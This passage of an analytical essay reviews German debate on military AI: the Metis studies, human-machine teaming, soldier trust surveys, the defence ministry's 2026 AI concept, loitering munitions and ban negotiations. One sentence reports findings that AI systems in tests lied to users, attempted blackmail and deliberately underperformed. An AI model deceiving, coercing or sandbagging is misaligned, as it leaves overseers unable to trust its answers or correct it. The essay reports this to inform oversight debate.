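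They also argue that resisting might be wrong. If the system sees far more than a soldier can, a soldier who overrules it may endanger the whole squad, and a machine in charge could prevent friendly fire. Sauer and Werner disagree, because a machine whose own existence is worth little would be sending people into danger. Sparrow and Henschke consider two versions of this worry, that machines would use soldiers as mere tools and that they would hold arbitrary power over them. They answer that soldiers already accept much the same from human commanders. But they remain uneasy about machines that send people to their deaths, and they admit that the contrast between the two creatures is overdrawn, since a squad might take orders from an AI under a human general's command.

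Scharre and Sparrow (2023) discussed the disagreement directly in *AI*, an episode of a US Army War College podcast. Scharre, like Sauer and Werner a year later, took the minotaur as a warning. He argued that armies can choose how they use a technology, and that there may be tasks only people should do even if machines could do them. He added that armies were adopting AI slowly, and put its share of the Pentagon's budget at about 1 percent. But he conceded that his own metaphor comes from chess, where teams of people and computers were for a time better than either alone, but where programs are now so strong that the human just gets in the way. Similarly, Paul Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites research outside chess that found human-machine teams did worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

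Other writers have tried to defend the centaur model by applying it to work done at headquarters. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* extends Scharre's idea to planning at every level of war, and Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* predicts that AI will help officers make strategic decisions faster and more accurately. But Sparrow and Henschke think machines will take over planning. Neither side has evidence from a war in which the two kinds of team fought each other.

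The warning in Study No. 40 holds even if minotaurs tend to win. In that case, officers under pressure will gradually adopt them, and an army that objects will need firm rules to stop this. Those rules will also put it at a greater disadvantage in battle, which Sauer and Werner do not discuss.

### Rules and experiments

Sauer had asked for a policy document twice before, and in 2022 he had argued that it would help Germany work with its allies. The 2024 study repeats this argument and adds more practical reasons. Companies would know what the armed forces are likely to accept and could plan their research. The Bundeswehr could also tell the public what it needs and which risks it wants to avoid. Sauer and Werner say the document should contain only fairly abstract principles and that officials could update it whenever necessary. This is their reply to those who fear that early rules would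 limit Germany's options.

But abstract principles give industry little certainty. A company that designs a targeting screen needs to know whether the operator must approve each vehicle or may approve an area in which the weapon can attack any tank, and the phrase "meaningful human control" is too vague to settle that. Leaving out such details will help the document last longer but make it less useful to engineers.

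Sauer and Werner hold that no single blueprint for control fits every use, and they expect experiments to supply the detail. They say troops should try out systems in exercises, against opponents who attempt to deceive them, and learn to handle output that is only probably right. They also want screens and training that prevent automation bias. Exercises could measure this bias if trainers slipped false targets into the list and counted how many the operators rejected at different speeds. The false targets would show whether an operator who approves everything has an excellent machine or has stopped checking.

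### Do soldiers distrust autonomy more than civilians do?

Troops may also refuse to use a system that looked good in a presentation. As evidence, the Metis study refers to ten years of surveys of the US armed forces, which repeatedly found soldiers more sceptical than the public about autonomy in weapons. Sauer and Werner don't name the surveys.

The claim most likely comes from a 2013 poll of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, who described it in Duck of Minerva's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). Fifty-five percent of respondents opposed fully autonomous weapons. Opposition was stronger among veterans and military families, and strongest among active-duty troops. These results match the claim, but a representative sample of 1,000 Americans would include very few active-duty troops.

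Other surveys match it less well. Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, discuss their survey of about 450 US troops who direct air strikes from the ground. They tended to prefer aircraft with a pilot on board over drones, especially when forces on the ground were under fire. The drones had remote pilots, so these doubts weren't about autonomy. The survey did not include civilians, and its answers dated from 2014 and early 2015. A critic in War on the Rocks objected that units fighting for the Syrian city of Raqqa had since asked for drones constantly.

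*Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024) is more relevant. In October 2023 Lushenko asked nearly 100 senior US officers to each rate their trust in nine imaginary AI systems. Trust fell sharply if a system carried out lethal attacks autonomously, and rose if it was precise, had human supervision and complied with international law. A month later he surveyed nearly 500 officer cadets, who were more trusting and more willing to accept misidentified targets. Again there was no civilian comparison. Lushenko wrote in January 2024 that scholars had yet to study systematically what shapes US soldiers' trust in these technologies, which is hard to reconcile with a decade of repeated findings. Soldiers clearly have doubts, but there is little evidence that they have more doubts than civilians.

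Acceptance of a system is a poor measure of its quality. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke distinguish between whether soldiers trust a system and whether it deserves their trust. Lushenko also says that cadets can learn to trust minotaur warfare, and that senior officers support systems they distrust. Exercises that only make troops comfortable with AI could therefore increase the automation bias that Sauer and Werner want to prevent.

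Civilian opinion depends heavily on the question. A Gallup poll found 48 percent of Americans against developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent in favour, but opinions changed if another country was thought to be working on them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). *Die Einschläge kommen näher* (Masuhr and Schaal, 2026) reports a German online survey from the second half of 2025, in which 87 percent wanted people to keep control of AI systems and 76 percent thought that protecting soldiers' lives should come before concerns about autonomous systems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 63 percent agreed with both. Asked about autonomous weapons, 41 percent were against them and 27 percent in favour. When the question specified that the machine would decide to kill, opposition rose and support fell by about ten points each. Masuhr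 and Schaal note that little can be learned about the troops' views from a survey of the population, so Germany still lacks a comparison between civilians and soldiers.

### The judgements of 2024 two years later

Sauer and Werner wrote that much military AI, even in other countries, was still theory or early testing. Their example of the Lancet already seemed at odds with this, and Lushenko had listed Gaza, Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine as places where autonomous weapons had been used. The judgement is now out of date for the leading users. Scharre, who in 2023 had called the Pentagon's efforts thin, later said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI was starting to play an important role on battlefields. *Neocentaur* describes higher headquarters that already delegate knowledge work to generative AI. Germany has moved more slowly. In *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI* (2026), Frank Werner (not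 Sauer's co-author) finds that the Bundeswehr has begun to buy loitering munitions but still seems to treat AI mainly as a supplement to traditional weapons and methods.

The other judgement, that machines do not really decide anything, is a claim about both ability and responsibility. Sauer and Werner thought that machines could not imagine possible futures or justify a choice, though they added "yet" and "for now". Current models plan over many steps, compare alternatives and give reasons for what they recommend. They might still judge a battle badly, because data are scarce and the enemy is trying to mislead them, but this now needs to be tested. CNAS raises a danger that Study No. 40 does not consider. In test settings, AI systems have lied to users, tried to blackmail them and deliberately performed below their ability, so an officer with plenty of time to question such a system could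 still get false answers.

The claim about responsibility doesn't depend on how capable the machines are. Sparrow remarks in his conversation with Lushenko and colleagues that a computer will not stand trial for war crimes. It also can't explain to a family why their son was killed. Even if an AI planned better than any general, someone would have to answer for the plan, and it would be unfair to blame an officer who had ten seconds to reject it.

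## Readiness to fight now, and how the recommendations were received

The studies from 2018 to 2024 mostly look several years ahead. In *Fight Tonight* (Study No. 47, 2026), the institute's director, Carlo Masala, asks what the Bundeswehr would lack if Russia attacked NATO territory well before 2029, the year by which Germany wants to be able to deter or defeat such an attack. An attacker chooses the time and place, so the defender has to fight with whatever it has that day. The major weapons Germany has been ordering will reach the troops in two to three years at the earliest, and Masala doesn't expect the Bundeswehr to have everything it needs before the early 2030s. He therefore looks for measures that would help sooner, many of them involving drones.

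### What Masala would buy first

Masala writes that uncrewed systems have made war faster and deadlier, and that the German army does not train enough for this. He wants all troops to learn to defend themselves against drones. Units throughout the army, not only special forces, should practise with small quadcopters, smoke and anti-drone rounds in a standard NATO rifle calibre, all of which are already on sale. He would put realistic training ahead of workplace safety rules where the two conflict. He also wants the Bundeswehr to examine more of the captured Russian equipment that Germany has acquired, partly to develop countermeasures.

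Masala's order of purchases begins with ammunition and spare parts, followed by electronic warfare and then short-range air defence. New anti-aircraft tanks won't be available in any number until the early 2030s, so he suggests stopgaps: interceptor drones at fixed sites, light vehicles armed with interceptor drones and machine guns, and active protection systems against incoming munitions on nearly all combat vehicles. The networks that connect command posts, sensors and weapons come fourth, together with loitering munitions and other platforms with autonomous functions. Long-range precision weapons are fifth, and logistics is last.

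Masala also argues that cheap, precise, disposable weapons that can be improved quickly should come before large, expensive ones. The army could apply this principle within each category, for example by buying interceptor drones before costly missiles. But he gives no costs or quantities, so a planner can't tell how much ammunition is enough before moving on to the next item. Putting logistics last is also odd in a plan for fighting at short notice, because a brigade in Lithuania can't use ammunition stored in a German depot until someone delivers it.

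Masala values autonomous functions because they protect German troops, make missions more likely to succeed and speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. He doesn't discuss which of these steps a person should control. Sauer is warier of speed. In *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, an essay from about 2022, he advises against accelerating military processes across the board to machine speed, because this could set off an uncontrollable escalation.

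These views are compatible. Sauer also regarded faster attacks as the main effect of autonomy, and an army can save a lot of time by sharing reconnaissance data faster while a person still approves each target. Masala was writing a short list of immediate measures, so his silence on control does not show that the institute has changed its position.

The silence still leaves a gap, because some of his purchases raise the question directly. If the army had to fight tonight, it would have to use them under whatever rules it had. Sauer's 2018 exception for automatic defences covered permanently mounted systems in simple surroundings. An interceptor drone launched from a light vehicle, over a battlefield where friendly drones and helicopters are also flying, hardly fits that description. Loitering munitions are a harder case, because Sauer's essay uses one fired by infantry in a town as an example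 of a weapon for which a person must both select and engage the target.

### The policy document arrives

When Sauer wrote the essay, Germany had no official strategy for autonomy in weapons. Brink and Stenglin reported in *KI im Militär* that it still had no military AI strategy when the Bundeswehr decided to buy loitering munitions. The defence ministry's AI concept, which took effect on 9 April 2026, closed the gap at least partly. The ministry (BMVg) published a version of it as *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The concept covers everything the ministry is responsible for, from personnel management to weapons, and only a few of its pages deal with control over the use of force.

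On those pages, the ministry sets out a position Germany shares with France. People control a weapon with autonomous functions if, among other things, they have suitable training, understand how the weapon works and how its surroundings affect it, and can monitor its reliability. They must set precise limits for its missions, including the aim, types of target, duration and area. They must also take responsibility for the decision to use the weapon and for any violations of the laws of war.

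In 2024, Sauer and Werner set three conditions for meaningful human control: understanding, intervention and responsibility. The ministry's list covers understanding and responsibility but does not mention the ability to intervene after launch, so a munition that nobody could call off could still satisfy it.

The ministry also distinguishes human control from human interaction. It says people should take part in selecting and engaging targets whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon requires it. Less interaction may be necessary in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city. Sauer's essay had drawn a similar contrast between a frigate defending itself against missiles on the high seas and infantry using a loitering munition in a town. He concluded that in the town a person must both select and engage targets, while the ministry does not specify how much interaction is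 necessary.

The main text omits other parts of his advice. He had wanted the Bundeswehr to reject weapons that recognise their targets by faces, body heat or other human features, and had proposed a review after five years. The federal government (Bundesregierung) reviews its arrangements for overseeing military AI "as needed", according to its reply to questions in parliament, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026). The public concept is based largely on a classified version, which may be stricter, but allies, companies and voters can't rely on rules they haven't seen.

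The ministry's concept was for AI, whereas Sauer defined autonomy by what a weapon does. A munition that homes in on radar signals by following a few fixed rules can choose its own target without anything most people would call AI. It is also unclear whether the conditions apply to such a munition, because the ministry refers in one place to weapons with "autonomous AI functions" and in another to "autonomous functions".

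The concept sets stricter requirements for records and training. AI systems must keep unalterable logs of their inputs, outputs and any changes, and safety-critical systems must record every step that led to a decision. Such logs could also serve the kind of arms control Sauer proposed in 2020, but the ministry wants them for its own audits and restricts access to people who need to know. The concept also requires staff to be able to spot faulty suggestions from an AI system, and to keep practising critical tasks without AI in case an enemy disrupts it. Both requirements address the blind trust in machines that Sauer and Werner had warned about.

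### Loitering munitions and drone defence

Sauer had asked for weapons and doctrine together, but the ministry announced its first two contracts for loitering munitions in April 2025, a year before the concept took effect. It did not name the suppliers and had ordered enough for troops to test, according to AFP's *Germany says adding explosive drones to weapons arsenal* (2025). When journalists asked whether the drones would operate autonomously, a ministry spokesman said that people would decide on the use of the weapons and that this would not change. That could mean that a person approves each target, or only that a person decides to launch.

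The army has since tested loitering munitions and reconnaissance drones together in an AI-supported network. It held a first series of tests in the Altmark in December 2025 and more complex ones at Ohrdruf in 2026, where the system engaged stationary and moving targets, according to the online military magazine SPARTANAT (2026). The army plans to give the 45th Armoured Brigade in Lithuania a working version in 2027. Sauer and Werner had called for this kind of trial in 2024, though they also wanted it to include opponents who try to deceive the system.

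In *Rolle neuer Aufklärungs- und Wirkmöglichkeiten in der Bundeswehr* (2025), the German government classified its answers on how many drones and loitering munitions the Bundeswehr had and how many it planned to buy. This secrecy has obvious military reasons, but it gives Russia even less reason to assume German restraint.

Progress on drone defence is harder to judge. Sauer had asked for widely available defences in 2022. In November 2023 the Bundeswehr's most senior officer, Carsten Breuer, set up a drone task force. The Bundesregierung's *Erste Ergebnisse der Task Force „Drohne“* (2024) covers its work. The Bundesregierung told parliament that the ministry wanted the task force to find quick ways of closing gaps in reconnaissance, loitering munitions and defence against small drones. By February 2025 the ministry was handing coordination to a steering board. It classified its answer on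 whether basic training included drone defence. Masala's complaint in March 2026 suggests that most soldiers were still not well prepared, whatever the army had bought by then.

### What Germany wants banned

In 2018 Sauer urged Germany to push harder for a binding ban on selecting and engaging targets without human control. In his 2022 essay, he thought the Geneva talks were unlikely to produce an agreement the major powers would accept, because the talks require consensus. He suggested that Germany adopt national rules first, which would make its diplomacy more credible.

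In Germany, by contrast, the government told parliament in February 2025 that it supported a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, although it had no national document in force. It wanted to outlaw fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate outside human control and to regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. The government was answering a question from the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), then in opposition, who had asked how the Bundeswehr could be ready for war with Russia if Germany restricted its own weapons while the United States, Israel, Russia and China refused to join. The government replied that the talks needed to include the leading military powers, but did not say what it would do if those powers stayed out.

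The German position has changed little since the Christian Democrats began leading the government in May 2025. In its reply of April 2026, the government again rejected fully autonomous weapons beyond human control and called for a ban on them, along with rules for other systems with autonomous functions. It did not repeat the phrase "legally binding". Germany and France are proposing a framework in which all members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would commit to certain measures that ensure human control. In 2026, negotiators were to draft elements of a legal instrument for the convention's seventh review conference.

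BMVg defines lethal autonomous weapons very narrowly, which could limit what a German-backed ban would cover. Its definition, agreed with the Foreign Office, appears in a footnote to the AI concept. Such a weapon must be intended primarily to use lethal force against people alone. It must also perceive its surroundings, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, all without any human influence or control.

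An unsupervised drone that hunted infantry by their body heat would fall outside this definition if its software did not learn from experience. So would any weapon designed to destroy vehicles, even with the crews inside. Germany could still regulate these weapons under the second part of its policy, but the ban would not cover them. Sauer had warned against this approach in his essay, arguing that lists of criteria such as lethality and the ability to learn are useless in practice, and that serious discussion had moved on to which decisions people must still make.

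Germany also takes part in less formal efforts. In February 2026 it endorsed the closing declaration of a summit in Spain on the responsible military use of AI, and the government says it takes the declaration into account in the relevant regulations. This resembles sharing good practice, the least ambitious of the options Sauer listed in 2020.

### Pressure to go faster

Much of the public pressure on the government has come from people who want drones and AI sooner. The CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Aufbau einer Drohnenarmee* (2024), a draft motion for parliament, called for a "drone army". Bitkom (2025), the digital industry's association, said slow procurement and rigid rules were holding back drones and loitering munitions, and noted that nearly every German drone still needed its own operator. The far-right AfD called human control a "dogma" in its 2026 questions to the government, because it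 saw a conflict between ethical supervision and the speed of algorithms.

The AfD also asked whether buying large numbers of AI-supported loitering munitions might set off an arms race with Russia or China, an objection that opponents of rearmament raise more often. The government answered that credible deterrence was essential and that it was working in international forums to promote responsible use. It did not say whether it thought an arms race was likely. Asked who would be responsible if a software error led an autonomous system to attack civilians, it replied that this could only be assessed case by case. The AI concept, which took effect just over a week later, makes people responsible for such weapons but doesn't specify which people.

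Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues (2026), from the same university, offer the most detailed alternative to the Metis studies in *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz*, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. They base their proposals on a workshop with 53 German and Estonian participants. Like Sauer and Werner, they use the OODA loop, but they want machines to take over its last two steps. Weapons would decide and act on their own within a fixed "engagement box", and a human could step in. They expect such weapons to react faster and be less vulnerable to disruption. They also want one operator to direct many drones.

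Human intervention is the weak point, because jamming would cut the link it depends on. The only remaining control would be the limits the commander had set before launch. The ministry's conditions allow for this, but they require limits on target type, duration and area, and Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues mention only the area. Their other proposed safeguards include an ethics board, auditable records and clear liability for developers, operators and users. They also want people to have basic trust in the technology so that fear of mistakes doesn't paralyse decisions, whereas Sauer and Werner worried more about soldiers trusting it too much.

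This disagreement is about whether restraint puts an army at a disadvantage. Sauer's essay argues that national rules would cause no military disadvantage. He reasons that the Bundeswehr has no use for autonomous weapons aimed at people, and that it could use all others against military targets as long as people kept meaningful control. He adds that soldiers would want to keep control for their own safety, because AI handles unfamiliar situations badly and is easy to fool. His main example, the disappointing progress of self-driving cars, is out of date, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. His point about deception is stronger, because an enemy has every reason to try to fool an AI. Even so, an army is at a disadvantage if its rules make it lose some attacks to jamming, and Sauer would have done better to argue that this disadvantage is worth accepting.

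The AfD, Bitkom, and Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues all address the government or the Bundeswehr, and none responds to Metis. Campaigners for a strict ban would probably object more to the ministry's definition than to anything Sauer has written, although they could also criticise his softer wording of 2022.

### Influence or agreement

People interested in defence have circulated Study No. 47 beyond the institute. The news service Table.Media hosts a copy, and SPARTANAT's *Fight tonight* (2026) introduced the study to its readers and offered it for download. This does not show that anyone acted on it.

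Metis's influence would most likely appear in the AI concept, since Sauer had asked for such a document three times, but the main text does not mention the institute. The ministry refers readers to two research centres at the Bundeswehr's other university, in Hamburg, for expertise, and takes its principles mainly from NATO and from a declaration on human control that Germany joined in Paris in 2025. The missing reference proves little, because ministries mostly cite official texts and Metis can advise officials without leaving a public record. However, Metis advises the Policy Department, and the head of a different department, Innovation and Cyber, approved the concept.

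The ministry also has other academic advisers. At its request, the Bundeswehr universities in Hamburg and Munich produced *KI-Souveränität der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2026), a study of Germany's AI sovereignty with a focus on defence. Fraunhofer FKIE contributed to the study. It also helped set up the commission on the Future Combat Air System, to which Sauer belongs. Such contacts make it plausible that Sauer's ideas reached the people who wrote the concept, but they don't show that this happened.

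Similar wording is also poor evidence of influence. The government rejects weapons beyond human *Verfügungsgewalt*, a term Sauer used in 2018, but he was echoing a coalition agreement. The most likely case of influence is the ministry's distinction between control and interaction, including its contrast between the open sea and the city, because it closely resembles his essay. But Sauer wrote that experts already agreed on the basic concepts, so the ministry could have taken the idea from many others. The ministry did not follow his more distinctive advice, such as the five-year review and his rejection of definitions based on learning and lethality.

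The purchases can be explained without any influence from Metis. The war in Ukraine showed every European army what cheap drones could do, and the Christian Democrats and the arms industry were pressing for the same weapons. Masala endorsed the purchase of loitering munitions in March 2026, almost a year after the first contracts were signed, which largely rules out his influence.
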